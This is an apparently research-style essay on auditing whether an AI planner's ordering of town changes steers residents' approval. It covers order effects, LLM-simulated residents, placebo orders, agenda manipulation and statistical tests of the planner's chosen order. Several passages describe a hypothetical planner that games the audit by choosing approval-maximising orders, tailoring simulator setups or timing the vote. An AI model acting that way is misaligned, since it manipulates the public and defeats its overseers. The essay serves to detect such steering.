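The Stockholm case suggests that asking residents whether a plan changed their minds doesn't work well, and neither does describing another order and asking what they would have thought after it. Both would be much cheaper than testing different orders in practice.

During the trial, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge in 2006, more than twice the share who remembered doing so a year later. Eliasson concludes that people were unaware of more than half of the change in their attitudes. An audit that relied on recollection would therefore have reported less than half of the change.

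People underreported how much they had cut back on driving during the trial. Eliasson estimates from their accounts that private car trips into the charged area should have fallen by 5–10%, but the trips fell by about 30%. People's forecasts before the trial were about as far off. A standard transport model, which used no information about people's intentions, predicted a 17% drop in peak-hour traffic, and the real drop was 19%.

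If people can't predict how they will respond to a charge that begins in a few months, their guesses about how they would feel after a different sequence of changes deserve little weight. The University of Aberdeen reports that 62% of participants said congestion had fallen more than they expected, but this finding has a similar weakness because participants had to remember what they had expected.

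Under the town's endorsement rule, residents rated the old town as they remembered it. Evaluators should also collect ratings from the same residents before the first change, so that they can later see how much the residents' memories have changed. Where they can, they should also record behaviour, for example with traffic counters, because these records don't depend on memory.

### Order effects within a few minutes

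The order in which people consider cases can affect their judgement, even when nothing in the world changes. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) presented moral dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path. Participants saw the cases in random order and rated how good or bad each action was on a seven-point scale.

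When the switch case came first, 24% of people gave the two actions the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first. People who had just judged the push rated the switch more harshly, apparently to be consistent, but judging the switch first had much less effect on ratings of the push. This carryover took about a minute and is the same kind that ruins a crossover design.

The order of the cases affected philosophers as much as other academics. The researchers told half the participants to reflect on each case, consider how they might respond to different versions of it, and wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effect of order was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these dilemmas or already had a stable opinion about them. In an earlier experiment, 54% of philosophers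 treated the two cases alike after seeing them in one order and 73% after seeing them in the other, according to *Instability of philosophers' judgments* (2011).

Effects on general principles are less certain. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

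People in these experiments read about boxcars, which is different from paying a charge for a year, and the results don't show whether the effects would last until the next day. But they are a reason to distrust evaluators who claim to be immune to order effects. An expert panel that reads a plan one step at a time, in the planner's order, may judge the later steps by the standard it has just applied to the earlier ones. It would be easy to give panel members the steps in different orders and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

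### The noise an audit has to beat

People's answers also vary when nobody has changed anything. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 6–20% of answers changed when a comparison was repeated, which is a useful measure of this variation because the researchers did nothing to influence anyone. They also shuffled the patients' features and swapped which patient appeared on the left, so people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

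If everyone has a settled view and departs from it at one of those rates, independently each time, between 11% and 32% of people will give different answers on two occasions. Evaluators who interviewed residents before and after a plan, and attributed every switch to the plan, could therefore conclude that a plan with no effect had changed the views of nearly a third of the town.

Comparing whole groups avoids that mistake because the switches in each direction largely cancel out, but the noise still shrinks the gap between the two orders. At a 6% rate, the gap falls from 17.5 points to 15.4, and evaluators need 162 people per order instead of 125. At 20%, it falls to 10.5 points, and they need 352 people per order.

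Some of the variation was systematic. When the researchers fitted a model of each participant's choices to each session, the models differed more when the sessions were further apart, although the relationship was weak. Participants who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, so giving people more time may not help. The sessions were only days apart and the patients were hypothetical. Opinions about a real town could be firmer, since residents have to live in it, but over several years they have more time to change. The group with no changes is needed to measure that shift. If its approval of the planned town moves by five points in two years, a five-point change in another group isn't evidence that the plan had any effect.

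The study also shows how hard it is to retain participants. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five, within about two weeks. An audit that lasts three years could easily lose more. If the same kinds of people drop out of every group, evaluators can compensate by recruiting more people at the start. But if the charge-first group loses its angriest drivers because they are tired of being asked, its approval rate will rise and the two orders will look more alike than they are.

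### What short trials leave out

Even a well-run trial may be misleading about the full plan. Stockholm's trial lasted seven months, and the city switched the charge off before the vote. Support rose by another 12 points between the trial and December 2007, by which time the charge was permanent. People may have just needed more time. But T&E reports on a German survey in which people felt more positive about road pricing once it seemed unavoidable. If that is typical, people will judge a change more harshly while they can still get rid of it. The opposite might also happen, and drivers might tolerate a charge for seven months but fight a permanent one.

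Even a perfectly run small trial can get the effect of order wrong, because the benefit that might make an early charge bearable appears only at full scale. If 125 volunteers pay a charge through an app, the traffic doesn't get any lighter, so they pay and still sit in the queue. In Stockholm, traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth because everyone paid.

The choice of location can also bias the result. Geertje Schuitema, who led the Aberdeen study, advises holding a trial where the effects are sure to be positive, since a disappointing trial will probably reduce acceptance. That is sensible for a council that wants to win a vote, but an audit that followed this advice would test the towns most likely to come to accept the plan. Evaluators should instead choose towns at random from all those that might adopt it.

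A trial also changes the people who take part in it. If the town tries the charge for seven months before deciding on an order, its residents will already have experienced the charge when the buses arrive, so they can no longer get the buses first. Evaluators need to run the trial in other towns and accept that those towns differ from this one.

Testing different orders on real people may be impossible when one of the changes can't be undone. Suppose the plan includes demolishing the ring road and building houses on it. No one will demolish the ring roads of sixteen towns to find out whether demolition should come before or after the new buses. Closing the road for a year would give some idea, but residents would know that it could reopen, and nobody would be living on the site. Evaluators can test the reversible changes in different orders and perhaps use simulated respondents for the rest,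 but they should report any verdict on the demolition as a prediction.

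## Using simulated people to try orders that cannot be run

In a simulation, the council can demolish the ring road before the new buses arrive in one run and after they arrive in the next. Evaluators give a language model a description of a resident, tell it to answer as that person, and take it through the changes one by one. Then they return to the same starting point and try another order. Taking 1,000 simulated residents through all six orders of three changes requires 6,000 runs. Each run starts fresh, which avoids the carryover effects that invalidate a crossover trial with real people.

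Researchers already use language models to judge policies. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. It also describes earlier work on universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 simulated people.

### Setting up the runs

An order audit with simulated residents has six steps:

1. Build the respondents. Evaluators interview and survey a sample of real residents, then give the model one person's answers at a time.
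2. Fix the starting state. Before anything changes, each simulated resident rates the old town, the finished town and the rival, and evaluators check the ratings against the real person's. Every order starts from the same saved record.
3. Apply the changes. The model reads about each change as it happens, in the same words whatever the order.
4. Ask the question that the endorsement rule specifies.
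5. Repeat each run several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.
6. Compare the results with real groups, for any orders that evaluators can test on people.

In the third step, whoever writes the descriptions has a lot of influence over the simulated people's reactions. A writer who mentions furious drivers has already decided how residents react. The descriptions should contain only facts such as fares and journey times.

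The second step is hard because, unless evaluators retrain the model, any new preferences a simulated resident develops exist only in the text that the model reads next. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six simulated Koreans discuss a policy question for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of participants changed position. But in five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when the researchers hid the other participants' contributions from each participant. On six of seven questions, it also made little difference whether a group began evenly split or all on one side. When the researchers restated each participant's starting position in a single line, far fewer participants changed position.

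A plan can falsely pass this test in two ways. If evaluators don't restate residents' original views, every order may end with the same level of approval because the model drifts back to its usual answer. If they restate those views at every step, every order may give the same result because the simulated residents can't change their minds. Evaluators can check for drift by running the simulation with none of the planned changes. They can also start some runs from very different views. If those runs all end with the same views, the simulator probably can't preserve the effects of earlier events either.

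### How closely simulated people match real ones

The most encouraging evidence comes from simulations based on detailed interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. A model then answered questions from the General Social Survey as each person. When given only demographics, it matched 60.4% of the person's answers, hardly better than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. When given the interview and survey, it matched 72.8%. When the people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

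Results are weaker on new kinds of questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, and the same model with no personal information scored 0.734. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20, and the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

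The twins also showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, probably because the model's training data covered the classic experiment. An order audit is a new experiment, so Peng and colleagues' results are likely the better guide to it.

Simulations also tend to exaggerate the effects of experiments. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their participants and on simulations of them. Simulations built from demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those built from interviews and surveys by 4.9. The number of people a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, so evaluators who planned a trial around an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people they need. However, the simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92. If that holds beyond five experiments, simulations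 could help evaluators choose which orders to test on people, but not predict how large the differences between orders will be.

Simulated people may also show a gap between orders where real people would show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison covering 156 experiments. Depending on the model, simulations produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

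### Knowing an effect without reproducing it

A model can correctly predict how people will react and still fail to reproduce that reaction when it simulates them. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 30 classic social experiments. They first asked each model which direction the effect would take, then had it play the participants. They scored each model by subtracting the share of results in the wrong direction from the share in the right direction. The best model scored 0.847 when predicting and 0.453 when simulating, with 66% of its simulated effects in the right direction and 21% in the wrong one.

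Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why this can happen. One is that simulated people can hold the same beliefs as real people but act on them differently. Suppose an intervention raises the share of people who think cooperation benefits them from a quarter to three-quarters. If real people cooperate only when they think this, cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. If simulated people's beliefs change in the same way but they always cooperate, the simulation shows no effect. In the town, a simulated resident might resent the charge as much as the real one does but be too agreeable to vote against it.

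The other reason is that a model can match each individual's behaviour and still get the group wrong. For example, two players each pick one of two options, then pick again. In one version of the game, the second player sees the first player's choice before picking again. Real people copy that choice, while simulated people pick the other option. Every player still picks each option half the time, so checking individuals would not reveal the error. But without seeing the choice, the players agree half the time, and seeing it raises this to always among real people and lowers it to never in the simulation.

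The simulations did worse when more stages lay between the intervention and the outcome. This is a problem for an order audit, because each change affects habits and conversations, which then affect reactions to the next change. On experiments about networks and communication, the models' average score was 0.011, meaning they predicted the wrong direction about as often as the right one. Giving the best model its own prediction before the simulation raised its overall score only to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance.

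Evaluators should therefore also ask the model directly which order would end in more approval. These forecasts may be less accurate for a new town than for classic experiments, whose results the models may have partly memorized. But if the forecast and the simulation give opposite results, that pair of orders is a good candidate for a trial with people.

### Errors that cancel between orders

Some of a simulator's errors cancel out when evaluators compare two orders. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's result from another's removed it. Similarly, a simulator that always overstates approval by 15 points would still give the correct gap between two orders.

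The simulator could still give the wrong verdict. If real approval is 60% with the buses first and 40% with the charge first, this simulator gives 75% and 55%. The gap is still 20 points, but both orders now pass the town's 53% threshold, so the plan wrongly appears order-invariant.

Data from real people can correct this. Zerhoudi estimated the constant error for each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Evaluators could do the same with orders they have tested on people. If the simulator overstated approval by 13 points after one tested order and by 17 after another, they would subtract the average, 15, from its predictions for the untested orders. This correction would still be off by two points for each tested order, and it could be off by more for the untested ones.

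A lot of error remains even after cancellation. Zerhoudi's simulated differences between countries were wrong by 16.6 points on average. Of 14,388 differences, 20% were clearly within 10 points of the human figure, 32% were clearly not, and the rest were too uncertain to classify.

### Order effects that come from the model

Language models have order effects of their own, which evaluators could easily mistake for those of the residents. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave three models customer-service tasks that required looking up records from a list, then reversed the list and changed nothing else. When the models had no instructions about where to start, reversing the list changed the share of runs that started with a given record by 63 to 98 percentage points. When they had instructions, they nearly always followed them in either list order.

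These models were doing office work, but a model playing a resident with no strong opinion has equally little basis for choosing. If the question always lists the finished town first, that position may decide the answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated survey respondents. Reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while such effects in human surveys are generally modest.

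The order in which a language model receives information can also affect its beliefs. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model could reach different conclusions when given the same evidence in different orders, while a standard statistical model always reached the same final state. *Ask WhAI* (2025) found that when a model played a paediatrician, the strength of its beliefs about a case depended on the order in which it consulted other specialists.

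Memory can also cause errors in long simulations. A model may not be able to read a resident's full history at every step, so many systems store a shortened version. *RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built such memories twice from the same dated records, once in the original order and once in reverse. One method grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group, and its two memories had almost no records in common.

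The researchers then looked at cases where one of the two memories had lost the only record that supported the right answer. Models answered about 88% of questions correctly with that record and 21% without it. Putting it back restored accuracy to 88%, but adding an irrelevant record instead raised it only to 28%.

In the town, a memory like this might group the charge with the closing of the square, because both restrict drivers, and keep only the later one. A simulated resident who paid the charge before the square closed would then forget the charge. Real residents also forget, but evaluators would need evidence that they forget in the same way.

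### Placebo orders

Evaluators can measure these artefacts with *placebo orders*, which are pairs of runs that differ in an ordering that should not affect the result. The most useful kind keeps the date of every change but reverses the order in which the model reads about the changes, so both simulated residents have lived through the same history. Evaluators can also reverse the rating scale, or swap two events that no resident would care about, such as installing two camera posts on the same street.

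To check for random variation, Xu and colleagues compare how often answers differ between two orders with how often they differ between repeats of the same order. Suppose simulated residents' verdicts differ 30% of the time between the buses-first and charge-first orders, and 12% of the time between repeats. The order then seems to account for 18 percentage points. But if verdicts also differ 25% of the time between placebo orders, which is 13 points more than between repeats, up to 13 of those 18 points could come from how the model handles its text.

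Evaluators could run 20 placebo pairs and check whether the gap in approval between the real orders is larger than all 20 placebo gaps. If the real order had no effect beyond these artefacts, its gap would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being the largest. This assumes that the placebos disturb the model as much as the real comparison does, so swapping two camera posts is too mild a placebo for a complete reversal of the plan.

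A simulator that never responds to order would pass every placebo test, so evaluators also need cases where order is known to matter to people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Clinton was called honest by 50% of respondents when the question about him came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. A simulator that shows no difference in cases like this could easily miss order effects in the town. Unpublished results make a better test, because a famous poll may be in the model's training data.

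Kang also found a simpler reason a model might fail to respond properly. In 17 of 18 question pairs, a small model put nearly all its probability on one answer, so its answers couldn't shift by a few points as a population's can. Evaluators should check that simulated answers vary enough before comparing orders.

### Residents unlike anyone in the data

Even a simulator that passes these checks is based on data from before the plan. By the end of a large transformation, residents may have habits and beliefs that nobody has had before, and interviews at the start can't capture these.

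An order audit needs a simulator to follow changes within the same person for years, but predicting how people change is already hard over shorter periods. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) simulated 300 employees over six working days with 36 models. The models matched the direction of relationships found in published research 84.3% of the time, but they failed to reproduce how one person's feelings at work rise and fall together from day to day. Larger models were not reliably better at this.

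Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, but their results are less encouraging for this task. They expect larger models to improve quickly at simulating most opinions and behaviour. Progress was slower when models had to predict Americans' 2019 survey answers from the same people's answers in earlier decades, and for groups that appear less often in English web text. Larger models got no better at matching some human tendencies, such as risk aversion, which could affect how residents respond to an uncertain plan.

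Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulator that succeeded in earlier studies may still have systematic errors in a new one. They prefer statistical corrections based on human answers from the new study. Those answers don't exist for an order that nobody can run. Evaluators can reuse a correction from the orders they have tested, but they then have to assume that the simulator's errors are similar for the untested order.

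One useful test would use a city that introduces a congestion charge after a model's training data ends. Evaluators could record the model's predictions for each stage and compare them with the polls. Accurate predictions would make the simulator more credible for congestion charges, but would give much less reason to trust it for a town rebuilt around changes no city has tried.

### Who supplies the simulator

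The planner may well have the best model of the residents, since it needed one to write the plan. But evaluators shouldn't rely on that model, because the planner would then be supplying the evidence used to judge its own work.

Small choices in the setup give a planner plenty of room to influence the result. A planner could try ten reasonable setups and submit the one in which the plan passes. When Zheng and colleagues reworded only the instruction that told the model to play its role, the model's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) also found that only a few choices produced large differences, and that setups that did well on one measure could fail on another.

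Bias can arise even if the planner doesn't choose a setup to produce it. Suppose the planner drafts 100 versions of a plan, each of which would really get 50% approval whatever the order of its changes. The simulator's errors vary randomly between drafts, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The draft that scores best will get about 62.5% on average, only because its errors were favourable. If evaluators use the same simulator, they will get the same inflated score.

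Using a different simulator helps, but it may share some of the first one's errors. In Zerhoudi's data, 21% of the error variance was shared by all the models but varied between countries, while 42% was specific to individual models. If errors between drafts divide in the same way, a second simulator will have about a third of the first one's error, and its estimate will be 54.2%, still above the town's 53% threshold.

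Choosing a model from another developer should reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or use the same architecture. But it also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern as models became more capable. The most capable simulators, which evaluators would most like to use, may therefore share the most errors with a capable planner.

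Errors that simulators share could also favour particular kinds of plan. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. If a plan gives AI systems a larger role in the town, several simulators could agree and still all overestimate how much residents will like it.

Evaluators should choose the models, instructions and memory method before they receive the plan, and keep these details from the planner, who could otherwise tailor the plan to them. They could also run a simple statistical model alongside the language models, because its predictions would have different weaknesses. They should set aside some real residents' answers that neither the planner nor the simulator's builders have seen. If the simulator predicts those answers no better than always guessing the most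 common response, evaluators should disregard its predictions for untested orders.

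## When orders disagree: telling steering from other causes

Suppose evaluators compare two orders of the town's changes, and residents approve of the finished town after one order but reject it after the other. The planner may have steered them, but order can also matter for other reasons, some of which don't require anyone's values to change.

### Decisions that bind later ones

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies groups that settle connected questions one at a time. In an example adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three ministers decide whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They agree that the government can afford any two of the spending increases without a tax rise, but not all three.

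| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Raise taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes first, it unanimously rejects the rise. It then approves more money for education and health, each by two votes to one. A majority also wants more for defence, but the government rejects this because it would require the tax rise it has already ruled out. If the same ministers, with the same opinions, vote on taxes last, they approve all three spending increases and then have to raise taxes, although they all oppose doing so.

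In List's model, a person or group has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the answer they would give if they considered that proposition in isolation. They then consider the propositions in some order. If the propositions they have already accepted logically settle the next one, they accept that result even if it conflicts with their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition. List calls this "priority to the past". It suits governments that lose credibility when they break commitments, and courts that follow precedent.

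List proves that two orders can lead to contradictory answers exactly when the initial dispositions are jointly inconsistent, meaning that the propositions the group is disposed to accept can't all be true. If they can't, a largest possible set of them that can be true together leaves out at least one proposition. The set must imply that this proposition is false, because otherwise the proposition could be added to it. The group will therefore reject the proposition if it considers the set first, but accept it if it considers the proposition first. Conversely, if one order ends in "yes" and another in "no", the dispositions the group followed in the first order imply "yes" and those it followed in the second imply "no", so they can't all be true.

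One person can avoid the problem by having consistent views, but the ministers' majority views are inconsistent even though each minister's own views are consistent. List shows that better voting rules can't fully solve this. If a rule counts everyone equally, turns the votes on each proposition into a group answer in the same way, and has to settle every question, the order matters for some combinations of consistent individual views.

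For example, suppose three evaluators agree that the finished town should pass only if it is both pleasant and fair. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only pleasant, and one thinks it is only fair. "Pleasant", "fair" and "not both" each get two votes, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because that implies the town is both pleasant and fair while being neither. With an even number of evaluators, an equal split is enough to cause a contradiction, because a proposition and its denial then get the same number of votes.

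The sequence in which this panel votes could distort an order audit. The town passes if the panel votes on "pleasant" and "fair" first, but fails by two votes to one if it votes on the overall verdict first. If the panel used one sequence for the buses-first town and the other for the charge-first town, it could find a disagreement that had nothing to do with residents. The panel should take its questions in the same sequence every time.

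Whoever sets the order can exploit this. A minister who wants more money for defence would put spending first, and one who wants to block it would put taxes first. List notes that this requires enough information and computing power to find the right order, and a highly capable AI planner would probably have both.

Agreeing on an order in advance solves only part of the problem. Suppose taxes come first and Minister 3 cares most about defence. She can vote against the health increase even though she supports it. If the increase then fails, the government can afford to spend more on defence. A resident's vote on one step of the town's plan may also be tactical, so evaluators shouldn't treat changed votes on individual steps as proof of changed values. List proves that, under majority voting, nobody can gain by such a tactic if the group would reach the same answers in every order.

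A group can avoid this problem, but the solutions have drawbacks. It can accept only what everyone accepts, which lets any member block a decision. It can require a large enough supermajority, which prevents contradictory outcomes but can leave questions unsettled. It can let one person decide everything. The most attractive possibility is that the members happen to fit on a line from left to right, with all the supporters of any proposition on one side and all its opponents on the other. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, and the order in which the group considers propositions no longer matters. Residents might come close to this if most of their disagreements depend on how attached they are to their cars.

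The order of votes can also decide which of several rival plans wins. Suppose a third of residents rank the finished town first, the old town second and the rival without a charge last. Another third prefer the old town, then the rival, then the finished town. The rest prefer the rival, then the finished town, then the old town. So two-thirds prefer the finished town to the old one, two-thirds the old town to the rival, and two-thirds the rival to the finished town. If the council holds a vote between any two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third will always win if residents vote honestly.

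Barberà and Gerber (2017) show in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that the order can still matter when voters are strategic. Under the two common procedures they study, the person who sets the order can't use it to change the outcome if one option would beat each of the others head to head. The town's endorsement rule avoids the problem by having residents rate all three options at once.

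### Learning and substitution

Residents can also learn different things from different orders. Those who had the buses first saw that buses alone did little to thin the traffic, so they may accept the charge as necessary. Those who had the charge first saw how hard it is to pay without an alternative, but never saw how little the buses achieved alone. Both groups may want the same things from a town and disagree only about what it takes to get them. Beliefs are part of the value state, so this is still order dependence, but accurate information may correct it.

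Another ordinary cause is that public goods can substitute for each other. Carson, Flores and Hanemann (1998), in *Sequencing and Valuing Public Goods*, show that people are then willing to pay less for a good the later it comes in a list. By their definition, two goods are substitutes if people want more of one when the price of the other rises, after being compensated for the increase. Substitutes also compete for the same limited income. An earlier version of the work, *On the Creation and Destruction of Public Goods* (1993), adds that a good's value can fall arbitrarily close to zero if it is placed far enough down the list.

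Suppose a household would pay £60 a year for the buses alone and £50 for the car-free square alone, but only £80 for both, because either one makes the centre easier to enjoy. The square then adds £20 if it comes after the buses, and the buses add £30 if they come after the square. Now suppose each costs the household £25 and residents vote on each step. If the buses come first, residents accept them but reject the square. If the square comes first, they accept both.

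The household's preferences are the same throughout, and so is the value of the complete package. Let *e* be the least the household needs to spend to stay as well off as it was at the start. Its willingness to pay for a change is the amount by which the change lowers *e*. With the buses first, the two amounts add up to

[*e*(neither) − *e*(buses)] + [*e*(buses) − *e*(both)] = *e*(neither) − *e*(both)

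The middle terms cancel in either order, so substitution can explain why people vote differently on individual steps, but not why they judge the finished town differently.

Losses work the other way round. A driver might want £30 in compensation for losing parking in the square while the side streets still have spaces, but £70 once those spaces have gone. A planner that polls residents after every step would therefore tend to see small benefits and large burdens from the later steps, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

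Substitution doesn't explain every order effect in surveys of this kind. In *The Causes of Order Effects in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Clark and Friesen (2006) point out that such effects appear even when people value each bundle as an alternative to the others, which rules out substitution and limited income as explanations. In their own experiments, where people valued goods for actual purchase, the order mattered when the goods were for the participants' own use but not when they would go to charity.

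Earlier questions may also affect answers. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* finds order effects from attitude questions asked before people valued climate policies. This is another reason to give every group the same questionnaire.

### Chance, information and time

Evaluators can narrow down the cause by first checking for chance, the simplest explanation. They should compare the gap between orders with the differences between districts that followed the same order. If approval in the buses-first districts ranges from 50% to 66%, an eight-point gap between the two orders is weak evidence that the order mattered.

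With only a few districts, a permutation test is a simple way to make this precise. Suppose four districts follow each order. Evaluators can attach four "buses first" labels and four "charge first" labels to the eight districts in 70 ways. If every buses-first district has higher approval than every charge-first one, only the real labelling and its exact reverse give such a large gap between the averages. If the order has no effect and evaluators assigned it at random, the chance of a gap that large is 2 in 70, or about 3%. With three districts per order there are only 20 labellings, so the chance of the same complete separation would be 10%.

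If the gap is too large to be due to chance, evaluators should give both groups the same facts and ask again. The facts should include what each group missed, such as how much traffic remained when the town had only the buses. Direct experience may work better than a fact sheet. In *The Role of Question Order and Respondent Experience in Contingent-Valuation Studies*, Boyle, Welsh and Bishop (1993) found no effect of question order among experienced Grand Canyon white-water boaters, but question order did affect some estimates for less experienced boaters. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments showed order effects despite their expertise, so experience of the thing itself may help more than practice at judging.

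When information closes the gap, evaluators should look at which group changed its view. If the charge-first residents become as favourable as the buses-first ones, the buses-first order had shown people something true that the charge-first order hadn't. If the buses-first residents become less favourable, their approval had depended on not knowing something. The order could still be steering if the planner chose it for that reason.

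Evaluators should then check whether the remaining gap lasts. The town's rule allows for this with another round of questions after two years. A gap that fades may come from fresh resentment, or from one group having had less time to get used to the charge. Even a temporary gap can matter if the council makes a permanent decision before it fades. A planner could schedule the binding vote for the few months when the planner's order looks best.

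### Finding the steps responsible

If the gap survives these checks, evaluators need to know which steps cause it. They can use the pairwise model that Chen and colleagues build on:

*y* = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢⱼ*I*ᵢⱼ + *ε*

Here *y* is final support, *β*₀ is the average, and *I*ᵢⱼ is 1 if change *i* comes before change *j* and −1 if it comes after. *β*ᵢⱼ measures how much the order of that pair matters, and *ε* is noise. Reversing a pair changes predicted support by twice its *β*.

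Take the six results of the constant-pull model, where A is the buses, B the charge and C the square. Fitting the equation gives these effects:

- Support is 0.131 higher when the charge comes before the buses.
- It is 0.075 higher when the charge comes before the square.
- It is 0.056 higher when the square comes before the buses.

The charge and the buses are therefore the pair to investigate first. The equation comes within 0.023 of all six results, but it gives the wrong verdict for "buses, charge, square", which it puts at 0.490, below the pass mark of 0.5, when the model's actual result is 0.5125. Evaluators should use the equation to find the important pairs and take the verdicts from the measured results.

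They can also start with a passing order and swap neighbouring changes until the verdict flips. On the route from BCA to ACB through BAC and ABC, support falls from 0.675 to 0.60, 0.5125 and then 0.4125, and the verdict flips when the charge and the square change places. On the route through CBA and CAB, support falls to 0.625, 0.45 and then 0.4125, and the verdict flips when the charge and the buses change places. Checking only one route would have attributed the flip to a single pair.

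Sometimes the result depends on how late a change comes, regardless of which changes come before it. *Regression Models for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2021) compares the pairwise model with one based on each item's absolute position, and recommends averaging over models. Only position matters in the constant-pull model, while relative order also matters in the bus-habit model. With only three changes, the position model has five free parameters to fit six results, so it would fit almost any results. Evaluators need a plan with more changes to tell the two explanations apart.

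Some pairs can't be tested because their order is fixed. The cameras always come before the charge, so no admissible order shows what would happen if they came after it. Chen and colleagues drop such pairs from the model because their effect can't be distinguished from the constant term. In their case study of six survey questions, one question asked people to recall a detail from another, so the order of that pair was also fixed. The order of the remaining pairs significantly affected scores.

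### How unusual the planner's order is

None of these checks shows why the planner chose its order. Evaluators can get some evidence by ranking that order among the alternatives. Suppose the planner proposed BCA. In the constant-pull model, the six orders rank as follows:

| Rank | Order | Final support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BCA: charge, square, buses | 0.675 |
| 2 | CBA: square, charge, buses | 0.625 |
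| 3 | BAC: charge, buses, square | 0.600 |
| 4 | ABC: buses, charge, square | 0.5125 |
| 5 | CAB: square, buses, charge | 0.450 |
| 6 | ACB: buses, square, charge | 0.4125 |

The planner's order ranks first, 0.129 above the mean of 0.546. This looks suspicious but could be luck, since a planner that picked an order at random would choose the best one a sixth of the time. In the six-change town, a random pick would rank first of 180 only about 0.6% of the time.

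Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that the planner is maximising approval, in which case it will certainly choose the top order. Suppose also that it otherwise chooses at random. If the planner then chooses the top order, the probability of steering rises to 40% when there are six orders and to 95% when there are 180.

Short plans can still provide good evidence if the same planner has written several. Given ten unrelated plans with six possible orders each, a planner that ignored approval and chose at random would pick the order with the highest approval in five or more plans only about 1.5% of the time.

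When evaluators can't test every order, they can compare the planner's order with a random sample. If *b* of *m* sampled orders do at least as well, the chance of ranking so high by luck is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). With 60 sampled orders, none of which does as well, that is 1/61, or 1.6%. The 1 added to each number counts the planner's order itself. Without it, the result here would be zero, which no finite sample can justify, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*.

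An order can rank unusually high without being much better than the others. When the pulls were weak, for example, the six orders ended so close together that coming first would have gained the planner almost nothing. Evaluators should report both the rank and the size of the advantage. In *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (2019), Chikina, Frieze and colleagues make the same distinction when testing whether electoral maps are unusual.

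This kind of comparison is best developed in the study of electoral maps. Analysts generate thousands of maps that follow the legal rules and see where the real one falls among them. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) found that New Hampshire's maps for its State Senate and Executive Council were often outliers, and concluded that their drafters may have had partisan interests. *Simulated redistricting plans for the analysis and evaluation of redistricting* (2022) compares Georgia's congressional map with 5,000 simulated ones and warns that such a comparison alone isn't conclusive evidence of gerrymandering.

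The choice of measure matters too. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) notes that an extreme number of districts won is easier to interpret than an extreme value on a more abstract measure. For the town, evaluators should rank orders by the share of residents who prefer the finished town under the endorsement rule. If they tried ten measures of satisfaction, the planner's order might well come first on one by luck.

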